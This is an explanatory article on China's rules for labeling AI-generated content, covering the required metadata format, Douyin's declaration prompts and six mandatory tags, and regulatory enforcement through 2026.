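# How Douyin and ByteDance comply with China's AI content labeling rules, and how TikTok's labels differ

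## What do China's rules require of a video platform?

AI content labeling means marking text, images, sound or video made or altered with artificial intelligence so that people can tell. Chinese law requires it. The rules in force since 1 September 2025 provide for an explicit label, which users can see or hear, and an implicit label, which is data in the file that software can read but users do not normally notice. Companies that generate the content must label it, platforms that spread it must check for labels, and people who post it must declare it.

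ByteDance, a Beijing technology company, comes under these rules through Douyin, its short-video app for the Chinese market. Its other short-video app, TikTok, does not operate in China, a TikTok policy director told Canadian parliamentarians in October 2023, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca (2023). The two apps are therefore subject to different laws. In the United States, a joint venture has run TikTok since January 2026. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported, and the venture sets content moderation policy for American users, according to Fortune (2026).

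The main texts of China's rules are a 2022 regulation, a more detailed one from 2025, and a technical standard that specifies sizes, durations and file formats.

### The Provisions

The oldest of these texts is the *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, 2022). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the Provisions with the industry and public security ministries, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The Provisions define "deep synthesis" as techniques that use algorithms such as deep learning to generate or alter media. The definition covers face swaps, cloned voices, text generation, image repair and digital characters.

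Article 16 requires anyone who provides a deep synthesis service to add a technical mark to whatever users make with it, and to keep logs. The mark must not get in the way of normal use. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where the result could confuse or mislead the public, and lists the services it has in mind:

- chat and writing tools that imitate a person
- synthetic or imitated voices
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and bodies
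- immersive realistic scenes
- any other service that generates or "significantly alters" content

A provider whose service falls outside the list must still offer users a labeling function and tell them they can use it. Article 18 forbids any organization or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of mark.

The Provisions required a label to be conspicuous and in a "reasonable" position, but they did not specify its wording, size or duration, or the format of the technical mark. They also set no threshold for a significant alteration, which matters for an app with many filters. The larger gap for a video platform was that the labeling duties applied to whoever provided the synthesis tool. No article required a platform to look for labels on videos that people had made elsewhere.

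Guidelines that filled in some of the detail were finalized on 25 August 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the draft called for a text label in the corners of the screen, at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen.

### The Measures

In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. English translations include the CAC's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), translated from the regulator's own page, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which reprints a version by China Law Translate. In a statement carried by zgm.cn (2025), a CAC official said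 the Measures refine the labeling duties in earlier rules, and that labels are meant to alert the public and help the authorities trace content to its source. Roughly speaking, explicit labels alert the public and implicit labels help with tracing.

Article 3 now defines AI-generated content as any text, image, audio, video, virtual scene or other information generated or synthesized with AI, without reference to particular techniques.

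Article 4 sets out the rules on explicit labels for each medium. It applies only to services covered by the Article 17 list in the Provisions, but that list is broad because it ends with a catch-all.

| Medium | Where the explicit label goes |
|---|---|
| Text | At the start, end or a suitable point in the middle, or in the interface around the text |
| Audio | A spoken notice or a rhythm at the start, end or middle, or a notice in the interface |
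| Images | A suitable place on the image |
| Video | The opening frame and a suitable place around the player; optionally the middle and end as well |
| Virtual scenes | The opening screen; optionally during use |

If a service lets users download, copy or export what they have made, the exported file must also contain the explicit label. A notice shown only in the app's interface is not enough.

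Article 5 makes the 2023 technical mark more specific by requiring an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. The label must record that the content is AI-generated, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. The article encourages but does not require digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself.

Article 9 contains the main exception. A generation service may provide a file with no explicit label if the user asks for it and the service's user agreement makes clear the user's own labeling duty and responsibilities. The service must then keep logs, including information about who received the file, for at least six months. Nothing in the Measures lifts the metadata duty, so a video without an explicit label should still contain the required metadata.

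Article 10 requires users who post AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. It also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, to supply tools or services for doing so, or to harm others' rights through improper labeling. This ban is broader than Article 18 of the Provisions because it also covers forgery and the supply of tools or services, but it is narrower in one respect because it adds the word "maliciously."

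App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labeling materials (Article 7). Services must explain their labels in the user agreement (Article 8) and provide labeling materials when they file algorithms or undergo security assessments (Article 12). Under Article 13, the relevant regulators handle violations using other applicable laws and regulations. The article sets no fines of its own.

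### How a platform decides what to tell viewers

Article 6 fills the gap in the Provisions. It requires platforms that distribute content to check each upload for evidence that it is AI-generated, and the wording of the label viewers see depends on that evidence.

1. The platform reads the file's metadata. If an implicit label there makes clear that the content is AI-generated, the platform adds a conspicuous notice around the video telling viewers that it is generated.
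2. If the platform finds no implicit label but the uploader has declared the content as AI-generated, the notice tells viewers that it may be generated.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, it treats the video as suspected AI-generated content and the notice says so.
4. If none of this turns anything up, Article 6 calls for no notice.

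In each of the three cases that lead to a notice, the platform must also write the content's status, its own name or code, and a reference number into the file's metadata. A declaration made on one app can then carry over to another, as long as the file keeps its metadata. The platform must also provide the labeling function and remind users to declare AI-generated content.

The three grades of certainty depend on the kind of evidence, not on how likely the video is to be synthetic. A creator who says "I made this with AI" gets the weaker wording, "may be", although nobody is better placed to know. Presumably the drafters reasoned that a platform can't verify a creator's statement, whereas metadata includes a provider's name and a reference number that someone can look up. Even a clip with "AI-generated" plainly visible in the corner only has to be labeled as suspected if its metadata is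 missing and the uploader says nothing.

Article 6 also leaves detection, the hardest part, almost entirely to the platform, and specifies no method or error rate. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reported that one of the six practice guides issued in August 2025 by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, outlines a detection framework. But a practice guide is not a binding standard. Douyin's own rules determine how it implements these requirements in upload screens and on-screen notices.

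### What the national standard adds

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the Measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that "GB" marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one, and that compliance staff may find a mandatory standard more useful in practice than the law above it. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes GB 45438-2025 as the country's first mandatory national standard on AI.

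For a label inside a video, the standard requires text that combines "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI" with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesized) or both, so "AI" alone is not enough. The text must appear in the opening frame, at an edge or corner, in a legible typeface. It must be at least 5% as high as the frame's shortest side and stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high, up from 20 pixels in the 2023 draft.

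Zhang Xiaowen's commentary *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), on a state news site, gives other figures: a label within the first three seconds and at least 5% of the frame's width. It cites no clause for either figure, and neither appears in the standard's text.

The rules are looser for a notice in the app's interface than for one in the picture. The notice must use the same combination of words in a legible typeface and color, and it must be shown continuously, near the content or elsewhere on the screen. There is no minimum size. Because Article 6 has platforms put their notices around the video, these looser rules seem to fit Douyin's own notices more closely, while the 5% and two-second rules apply to the tool that made the clip.

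The standard's most exact requirements are for the implicit label. The file's metadata must include a field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content) and whose value is a string with seven entries.

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if it is suspected to be |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the content |
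| ReservedCode1 | Optional data with which the generation service protects the content and label against tampering |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional protective data from the platform |

The values of Label match the three grades in Article 6. The example record below is for a video that a user made with one company's generator and posted on another's platform. The names and numbers are invented, but the long string in ReservedCode1 is the sample signature from the standard.

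```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "GeneratorA",
  "ProduceID": "A-000123",
  "ReservedCode1": "e862483430d978cbf828b8b24296ef9328d843a0",
  "ContentPropagator": "PlatformB",
  "PropagateID": "B-987654",
  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

The standard has the generation service fill in both pairs of entries when it first writes the record, so before the upload, the two distribution entries would have repeated the generator's details. Because a file may hold only one such record, a platform has to complete the existing one rather than add a second. The record has room for only one distributor, so it cannot store the full history of a clip that has moved between apps.

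Software vendors have built the format into their tools. Alibaba Cloud has customers supply the same seven entries for a video, according to its product documentation page *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*. TC260 has also published companion guides, including coding rules for provider names. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* dates those rules to March 2025.

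The main weakness of the implicit label is that it is easily lost. Software that re-encodes a video without copying its metadata removes the label. The standard permits watermarks in the content itself but does not require them. The metadata's signature is also optional, whereas Content Credentials, the format TikTok uses, requires one. The rules rely mostly on the ban in Article 10 to prevent deliberate removal.

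### Generation services and distribution platforms

The standard distinguishes two kinds of service provider. A generation service offers the public AI tools for making content, including through a programming interface. A distribution platform spreads content online. ByteDance runs both. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) relays the regulator's account of a nationwide campaign that September. It lists Douyin among the platforms that had strengthened detection, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao among the generation services that had stepped up compliance with the labeling rules.

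If someone makes a clip with Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator, and posts it on Douyin, Jimeng must put the explicit label in the picture and write the metadata. Douyin must read that metadata, show viewers its own notice and fill in the distribution entries. If the user has obtained an unlabeled file under Article 9, the clip has no visible label, but Douyin should still find the metadata and give the clip its most definite notice. If Jimeng fails to write the metadata, Douyin must rely on the uploader's honesty and its own detector. The regulator can pursue the generation tool and the platform separately, and its April 2026 action concerned Jimeng and two other ByteDance products, not Douyin. If an AI effect is built into Douyin itself, Douyin would presumably have both sets of duties.

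### Duties added in 2026

The Measures only require a platform to remind users to declare AI-generated content. In May 2026 the regulator went further and required users to tag every short video before publishing it. China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists the tags: fictional or dramatized content, AI-generated content, marketing information, reposted content, personal opinions, and "no label required" for footage of real events. Viewers do not see the "no label required" tag. Uploaders can still choose the wrong tag.

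The order extended a trial on 12 platforms, including Douyin, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Platforms must check the tags on new videos and work through old ones in batches, adding or correcting tags where needed, according to China Daily's *每日一词* (2026). A separate rule on micro-dramas, serials in very short episodes that are popular on Chinese phones, followed on 1 September 2026. Micro-dramas made with AI must now carry a notice in a prominent place in every episode, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

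## How has Douyin put the rules into practice?

Douyin required its creators to label AI-generated content more than two years before the Measures did, but most of the software came later. In September 2025, Douyin announced a function that reads and writes metadata, and compulsory tags followed in May 2026.

### The 2023 rules

On 9 May 2023, four months after the Provisions took effect, Douyin announced 11 rules and industry initiatives on AI-generated content, according to Global Times' *Short video platform Douyin initiates 11 rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2023). The main rule required anyone posting such content to label it. MLex's *ByteDance's Chinese app Douyin issues standards for use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that this included livestream hosts, merchants and advertisers as well as ordinary users. The label had to be prominent, and the rules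 covered text and images as well as video, according to Sixth Tone's *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*.

Douyin said it based the rules on the Provisions and that creators would be responsible for the consequences of what they posted, according to SCMP's *TikTok’s Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content*. Unlike the Provisions, Douyin's rules put the labeling duty on the uploader. This was more useful for a video platform, since many clips come from tools the platform doesn't run.

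Yu Yang, a Tsinghua University professor, told Sixth Tone at the time that platforms notice problems sooner than regulators do, and that their measures could help the government write better rules. Article 10 of the Measures later made the creator's declaration a legal duty. This fits Yu's prediction, but it doesn't show that the regulator took the idea from Douyin.

The 2023 rules also covered digital avatars, the computer-generated figures that host some livestreams. Owners had to register their avatars under a real name, which Douyin presented as a way to protect these virtual identities, according to *China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI* (Dou, 2023).

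Alongside the rules, Douyin released a technical standard for labels and metadata. It also called for a unified data standard across the industry, according to Global Times' *Douyin asks publishers to clearly mark AI-generated content* (2023). In May 2024, Feng reported in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content* that the industry had not widely adopted Douyin's standard, and that Douyin was working on ways to automatically label AI content reposted from other services.

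The slow adoption mattered because metadata only works if the generator writes it and the platform knows where to find it. If other companies' tools didn't write Douyin's format, Douyin could not use metadata to recognize their output and had to rely on creators' disclosures or its own detection. The 2025 national standard solved this problem in principle by requiring everyone to use the same format.

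### The September 2025 upgrade

Douyin announced an upgraded labeling function on 1 September 2025, the day the Measures took effect. MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025) described two parts. One helps creators add a visible notice to their posts, and the other reads AI labels already in a file's metadata and writes new ones.

Reading metadata changed Douyin's position more than the new label did. Under the 2023 rules, AI-generated content might go unnoticed if its creator didn't declare it. Douyin could now detect such content from the file's metadata, provided that the generator had written the metadata and nothing had removed it since.

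Douyin had a growing number of AI-made posts to check. At its creator conference that month, it said such posts had risen 91% in half a year, according to *抖音2025创作者大会发布四大计划* (2025), a report on the Chinese news site 环球网. That figure presumably includes only the posts Douyin recognized as AI-made.

### Six required tags

The next change came from the regulator and covered more than AI. On 21 March 2026, the CAC said that inconsistent labeling across platforms had let fictional stories, staged marketing and AI-generated content go unlabeled (Yang, 2026, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*). The 12-platform trial began that month and included Kuaishou, Douyin's main short-video rival, as well as shopping and payment apps such as Taobao and Alipay.

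The nationwide order followed on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* (2026). MLex reports that platforms had until the end of May to add the function and until December to deal with unlabeled videos. The table gives an invented example for each of the six tags.

| Required tag | A video it would fit |
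|---|---|
| Contains fictional or dramatized content | Actors stage a quarrel between a bride and her mother-in-law |
| Contains AI-generated content | A generated scene of a street that does not exist |
| Contains marketing information | A paid recommendation for a hotel |
| Reposted content | A clip copied from another account |
| Personal opinion | Someone comments on the news |
| No label required | A family films its own dinner |

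Platforms may also offer optional tags. Before the choice was compulsory, a missing declaration was hard to interpret because the creator might have forgotten, not known the rule, or been hiding something. Now someone who wants to pass off a synthetic clip as real has to select a tag that is false or at least incomplete. A determined liar can still do that, but forgetting is a much weaker excuse, and creators who would never have opened a settings menu now have to choose a tag too.

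Viewers cannot see the "no label required" tag, so a video without a visible tag may be one whose uploader vouched for it as real, or an old one that the platform has not yet reviewed. Many uploaders also evidently chose the wrong tag or left it off. The Cyberspace Administration of China said in July that platforms had corrected or added tags more than 1.275 million times in about two months.

The categories also overlap. An AI-generated comedy sketch that advertises a noodle shop is fictional, AI-made and marketing, but the rule requires one tag. If the uploader picks "marketing information," the tag is true but doesn't inform viewers that AI was used. The separate duty under the Measures to declare AI-generated content still applies, so Douyin can't treat a truthful marketing tag as sufficient.

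In early June, a reporter for China's state broadcaster tested posting on all 12 pilot platforms (CCTV News, *六类标注必选其一*, 2026). Ten of them, including Douyin, required a choice from the six tags. Kuaishou had added two options of its own, for dangerous acts and disturbing content, and the microblogging service Weibo had added four. On the shopping platform JD and on Baijiahao, the publishing service of the search company Baidu, the reporter saw no tags and could still post with one click.

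Douyin did fairly well, but the test was narrow. The reporter checked whether the choice appeared on the posting screen, which is the easy part to build, but not how often people chose truthfully or whether a platform would catch a false choice. Liu Xiaochun, a specialist in internet law at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the broadcaster that accounts that deliberately choose false tags should face graduated penalties, and that platforms should teach ordinary users how the tags work.

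### How Douyin describes its current system

Douyin issued its own content labeling specification in the same month as the CAC's order. It requires creators to add the label "内容由AI生成" (content generated by AI) when they post something made with Douyin's AI effects or with another company's AI tool. The fullest description of how Douyin supports this rule is Douyin's anniversary announcement, published on 31 August 2026 to mark a year of the Measures. The company calls self-declaration an important lever, and much of what it lists is meant to get more people to declare:

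- Douyin has moved the declaration option to the first posting screen.
- It recommends an AI declaration when it finds signals such as relevant metadata in the file.
- It shows a pop-up to some users who have not made a declaration. Douyin says it limits these "strong" reminders to a certain range of content to avoid spoiling the experience, but does not define the range.

Douyin says it uses a set of detection models to find AI-generated content that creators still don't declare. It adds a visible label if it suspects a post is AI-generated, or if the metadata already contains an AI label. Viewers can also report a post under a complaint category for missing AI labels. Douyin says it checks these reports promptly and adds the label when it confirms them.

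Douyin automatically adds a visible label to videos that people make with AI and post directly through their Douyin accounts. It needs no help from the creator because the company runs both the tool and the feed. Douyin says it also writes or updates the implicit label, including distribution details, for all AI content posted on the app. It has begun checking old posts for labels that are missing or do not meet the rules.

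On paper, these steps cover the platform duties in Article 6 and in places go further. For example, the Measures require a reminder but do not mention anything like Douyin's complaint category for unlabeled AI content. It is harder to tell how much of this works, because the announcement, though presented as an account of a year's results, does not give the share of AI posts that creators declare or the error rate of the detection models.

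The wording of the labels is also somewhat unclear. Article 6 calls for a label saying that content "may be" AI-generated when a platform has only the creator's word, but the label Douyin tells creators to use states this as fact. Xiong's blog post *The Label Mandate* describes a third wording, a semi-transparent line in the lower left corner of Douyin videos saying that the work contains AI-generated content. Douyin's announcement does not explain how these labels relate to each other, or whether viewers can tell a confirmed case from a suspected one.

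In September 2026, Douyin announced a "trusted community" plan to improve self-declaration so that viewers can distinguish artistic work from records of real events, according to DoNews's *抖音发布“可信社区守护计划”* (2026). Douyin also plans to identify AI content from traces left by the generation process and to let users look up the source of a doubtful story.

### One clip, two uploads

Suppose a user asks Jimeng for a ten-second vertical video of egg-sized hailstones smashing windshields on a city street. The result looks like a bystander's phone footage. How Douyin handles the video depends heavily on whether the file still contains its metadata when it reaches the platform.

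If Jimeng follows the rules, the original exported video contains both the visible label and the metadata. The user selects this file in Douyin and finds the declaration option on the first posting screen. Douyin reads the metadata and recommends an AI declaration. The user accepts, chooses "contains AI-generated content" and posts the clip.

Douyin adds its notice for viewers, which should use the definite wording because the metadata is intact. It also fills in its own entries in the metadata, so anyone who examines the file can trace it to both services.

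If the user ignores the recommendation and tags the hailstorm post as a personal opinion, viewers should still see an AI label, because Douyin says it adds one whenever the metadata shows that one is needed. Douyin should also correct the tag and warn the user, as the CAC instructed platforms to do in May, according to China Daily.

A friend receives the Jimeng file, cuts off the first two seconds and exports the rest from an editor that does not copy metadata. If Jimeng showed its visible label only in those two seconds, the minimum under the national standard, the new file has neither the visible label nor the one in the metadata. The friend may simply have wanted a shorter clip.

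When the friend uploads this version, the recommendation to declare may not appear, since metadata is the only trigger Douyin names. A pop-up may still appear if the clip falls within the range Douyin has set. Either way, the friend has to choose a tag. If the friend chooses the AI tag, Douyin can label the clip to warn viewers and write a new metadata record. But Douyin has no Jimeng number to put in that record, so investigators can't use it to trace the clip directly to the generator.

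If the friend chooses "no label required," Douyin will still add a label itself if its detection models catch the clip. If they miss it, people in the city may well believe the clip is real footage of a storm. A viewer could report it, or Douyin could find it in a later review of old posts, but many people may have watched it by then.

For each case, this table shows the notice that Article 6 calls for and the value that the platform should write in the metadata's Label entry.

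| Version posted | Evidence available to Douyin | Notice for viewers | Label value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Jimeng's metadata | AI-generated | 1 |
| Copy, declared | The uploader's statement | May be AI-generated | 2 |
| Copy, undeclared but detected | Traces of generation | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |
| Copy, undeclared and missed | None | None | None |

All four rows describe the same synthetic hailstorm. The copies may also carry a hidden watermark. Xiong writes that Jimeng puts one in the video signal itself, where it can survive editing and screen recording. If Douyin reads that watermark, it could recognize the trimmed clip without any metadata. But Xiong's post contains errors, such as treating Douyin and TikTok as the same app, and Douyin's announcement doesn't mention a watermark reader.

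### Promotions for local businesses

Some AI videos are unacceptable on Douyin even when they are correctly labeled. Douyin sells deals for restaurants, hotels, beauty salons and other local businesses, which creators promote with videos of the food, the rooms or their own visits. In early December 2026, Douyin's local services business published stricter rules for AI in these promotions, according to 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范，倡导真人真实探店、真心分享、真诚种草* (2026).

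Creators must still label AI content, and they may not use AI to invent a shop, product or service or to make a portion look larger than it is. In the main service industries, such as restaurants, hotels and home repair, deal videos should in principle use real footage of the goods, places and results they show. AI may improve the picture quality, add light or smooth a transition as long as the real subject remains. The rules also forbid "excessive" beautification, so Douyin's reviewers will have to decide when an enhanced image no longer represents the real product.

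Douyin singles out two kinds of fake experience. The first is an AI-generated crowd. Creators may not invent queues or a rush of buyers to make a shop look popular, a ban that Securities Times's *抖音生活服务新规* (2026) also reported. The second is an AI-generated customer who "visits" a shop and gives an opinion of it. Douyin recommends that real people visit the shop and film their own reviews. AI can help present the information but cannot replace the visit or the personal endorsement.

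A label reading "content generated by AI" shows how a video was made, but a person about to pay for dinner wants to know whether the restaurant serves that dish and whether anyone has actually eaten it. Douyin may warn creators who break the rules, reduce their reach, deduct credit points, or restrict their right to promote products.

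## How well does the system work, and how has the regulator enforced it?

On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content effectively. They were the video editor Jianying, the AI character app Maoxiang, and Jimeng. The CAC did not name Douyin.

The regulator's action concerned Jianying, ByteDance's video editor for China, as MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) made clear. Some English reports instead used the name CapCut, which is ByteDance's video editor for other markets. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, wrote "CapCut, known as Jianying in China," and TechNode wrote only "CapCut."

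The CAC said the products had broken the Measures, the Cybersecurity Law and the interim measures on generative AI services, according to TechNode. Since the Measures set no fines, any penalty has to come from another law. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the people responsible.

Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of these penalties. The published reports don't identify the people, mention a fine on ByteDance, or specify whether the visible label or the metadata was at fault. Missing metadata would be the more serious failure for Douyin.

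On the day the Measures took effect, Douyin announced software to read and write labels. Nearly eight months later, the regulator found fault with three ByteDance products. Douyin wasn't among them, but this is only weak evidence that it complied, because the reports don't list the products that inspectors checked and cleared.

### Enforcement before and after April

On 25 November 2025, the CAC announced that it had taken action against apps under the Measures, including warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 12 February 2026, it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts in its first large action against posted content, as TechNode (2026) reported. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the February action the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory.

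The CAC's February notice named Douyin accounts in two of its five groups of cases. Two had posted AI-generated pictures and videos of fires that never happened. A third was among accounts that had put children's cartoon characters in violent or vulgar clips, including one of a pregnant Ultraman, the Japanese superhero. The CAC also punished accounts and online shops that taught people to remove AI labels or sold tools for doing so, which Article 10 of the Measures forbids.

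In each of the notice's cases about posted content, the CAC objected to something besides the missing label, such as a made-up disaster or a celebrity's cloned voice.

Two days after the April action, the CAC launched a wider campaign against AI misuse. According to gov.cn, its targets included disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content that officials call "digital swill." The CAC's September report on the second phase lists six groups of offending accounts, each with at least one on Douyin. In the same report, the CAC credits Douyin and other platforms with expanding their databases of faces, voiceprints and known violations.

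The CAC's July notice covered the six required content tags. All its published cases are staged dramas, such as a "single father" delivering meals with his child, and none involves AI. The CAC also had local offices summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not properly enforced the tags. In November, it issued a notice on AI fakes of public figures. The cases included Douyin accounts that used celebrities' likenesses or voices without permission to sell goods, and one that posed as a public figure to gain followers.

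Douyin publishes removal figures too. Its April 2026 notice covered AI videos that infringed other people's rights, for example through face swaps and stolen voices. In October it reported on malicious marketing accounts that used AI to mass-produce posts, and separately on fake personas, some played by real people.

| Announcement in 2026 | What it counts | Content acted on | Accounts acted on |
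|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, February | Unlabeled AI content on many platforms | Over 543,000 items | 13,421 |
| Douyin, April | AI videos that infringed others' rights | 538,000 videos | Over 4,000 |
| CAC, July | Breaches of the six-tag rule on many platforms, in about two months | About 241,000 videos removed; 1.275 million tag corrections or additions | About 21,000 |
| CAC, September | AI misuse of many kinds | Over 5.61 million items | Over 49,000, plus more than 2,400 websites and apps |
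| Douyin, October | Malicious marketing with AI, in about a month | 1.135 million videos | 507,000 |
| Douyin, October | Fake personas, with or without AI, 1–22 October | Over 47,000 videos | Over 20,000 |
| CAC, November | AI impersonation of public figures on many platforms | Over 47,000 items | 3,961 |

The rows in this table can't be read as a trend because their categories differ. The categories probably also overlap, so the same video may appear in more than one row. A large number could mean that a platform catches a lot of bad content or that it hosts a lot.

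In July, platforms corrected about five tags for every video they removed, which suggests that they treated most wrong tags as mistakes to fix. Douyin's October marketing figures work out to little more than two videos per account, which looks like people opening accounts in bulk. Douyin says it also steered another 302,000 accounts toward lessons and tests on its rules. None of these figures measures the share of AI videos that carry a label.

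### How much AI content carries a label?

The largest official numbers don't measure compliance either. About four months after the Measures took effect, generation services had labeled more than 150 billion items and leading social media platforms had labeled more than 220 million, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The first number includes text, so much of it is presumably chatbot answers that nobody posted. Dividing one number by the other therefore wouldn't give a compliance rate. That would require the number of AI-generated posts that should have had a label, which is missing. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) put the number of AI audio and video clips made in 2025 at over 2 billion, but this also counts clips made, not clips posted.

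The state broadcaster CCTV said in October 2026, without giving data, that the great majority of AI videos now had labels. This is consistent with Douyin's prompts and compulsory tags, but a reporter's impression can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

A proper audit would sample videos, independently identify the synthetic ones and count how many of those are labeled. Researchers have done this for TikTok and Instagram. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labeling under EU law, concludes from such work that labeling is partial and uneven across platforms. There appears to be no such published audit for Douyin.

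The closest Chinese evidence is a small newspaper test of AI images on several unnamed social platforms. 尹 (2026), in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, reported that the platforms labeled undeclared images within ten minutes, but not after someone had tampered with the files. The first finding is encouraging because an image may still get a label when its creator doesn't declare it. The test didn't cover video and was too small to give a detection rate.

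Experts told the newspaper that platforms could check uploads more thoroughly, but that fully checking every one would take a lot of computing power and slow down posting. Another expert pointed to the optional protective entries in the metadata, which can reveal tampering.

Detection also differs between companies. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center in Gansu, told Xinhua that content labeled on one platform may go undetected on another. The shared metadata format should reduce this problem, but no published test seems to have measured how often the metadata survives reposting on Douyin.

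### Real work with an AI label

A platform can catch more synthetic videos by making its detector more sensitive, but it will then flag more real ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ten million real videos, 100,000 of them would get an AI label.

Douyin doesn't publish its error rate, and figures for other detectors vary widely. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a May 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which three of five leading detectors wrongly flagged real news photos. The collective error rate was 13.3%, and one tool wrongly flagged 40% of the authentic images. The audit used photographs and didn't test Douyin's tools, so it shows only that false alarms can be common.

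A Chinese court has considered what a platform owes a user who says it wrongly flagged his work as AI-generated. In a case CCTV reported in November 2026, an unnamed platform decided that a user's short written answer contained undeclared AI content, so it hid the answer and barred him from posting for a day. The user, whom CCTV called Xiao Tang, said he had written it himself. He appealed without success, then sued in the Beijing Internet Court.

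The platform told the court that software and a human reviewer had both judged the text to be AI-generated. It refused to explain how, because the method was a technical secret. Authors normally prove originality with drafts, but the court accepted that nobody keeps drafts of a quick reply. The platform controlled the algorithm and its results, so the court expected it to provide reasonable evidence or an explanation. It provided neither, and the court found it in breach of contract. The platform had to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

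The ruling leaves platforms free to look for AI content and act on what they find. If other courts follow it, Douyin would need to explain a disputed decision in terms the user can understand. A court could reasonably ask a video creator for the original footage, which may make their case harder than Xiao Tang's.

Few platforms elsewhere seem to have planned for such disputes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human work mislabeled as AI. In China, the regulator's campaigns push platforms to label more, while the court's ruling gives them a reason to avoid mislabeling human work. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how Douyin balances the two.

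### Do viewers take any notice?

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the Measures took effect, Xinhua reported in February 2026. Xinhua didn't explain how the researchers measured skepticism or how many people they asked. AI videos also became more common and more convincing in those months, which could have made people warier even without labels. More skepticism is not always an improvement, because viewers may also start to doubt real footage.

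A better test would be to show the same clip to two randomly chosen groups, label it for only one, and then ask both what they believed. No such experiment on Douyin's labels seems to be public. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content on TikTok. But people can enjoy a video they know is fake, so engagement is a poor measure of whether they believe it.

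Recent scams give more reason to doubt how well the system works. In October 2026 the Chinese actress Wu Yue complained that an account had cloned her face and voice to sell skincare. The video carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content. CCTV reported that the product had sold 16,492 units in total, though some buyers may never have seen the video.

The "Xiaohai" videos, which appeared on Douyin and elsewhere, are perhaps a clearer example. They showed AI-generated boys with sad life stories selling goods. CCTV reported that many viewers bought things to help the boys even though the videos had AI labels. Douyin later acted against a network of these accounts for using a fake persona.

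The label's wording may be part of the problem, because "Contains AI-generated content" could describe a real boy in front of an artificial background. A trusting viewer can read the label and still believe the story. CCTV said the labels had become a "shield" for infringers. A campaign that began on 30 September bars platforms from relaxing their checks just because a video has an AI label.

### What about people who ignore the rules?

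The labeling rule is unlikely to deter people who are already breaking more serious laws, such as someone who clones an actress to sell face cream. China Youth Daily reported in July 2026 on AI "experts" whose makers hid the labels. One Beijing man bought protein powder that a self-described university expert promoted in a video, and found the quality very poor. In February, Xinhua's reporters had already found people openly selling label-removal services.

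The more AI videos on Douyin have a notice, the more convincing an unlabeled fake could be, because viewers may reasonably assume that a video without a notice is real.

Most people who post AI videos are not running scams. When the prompts and tags lead them to declare that a video is AI-generated, viewers get information they would otherwise lack. The rule also gives the authorities a simpler case to prove, because they don't have to show that a fake video of a fire caused panic if they can show that the uploader knew it was synthetic and didn't declare it.

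Intact metadata can also speed up an investigation. The Xi'an researchers said that in a single cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, investigators traced responsibility in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 hours before.
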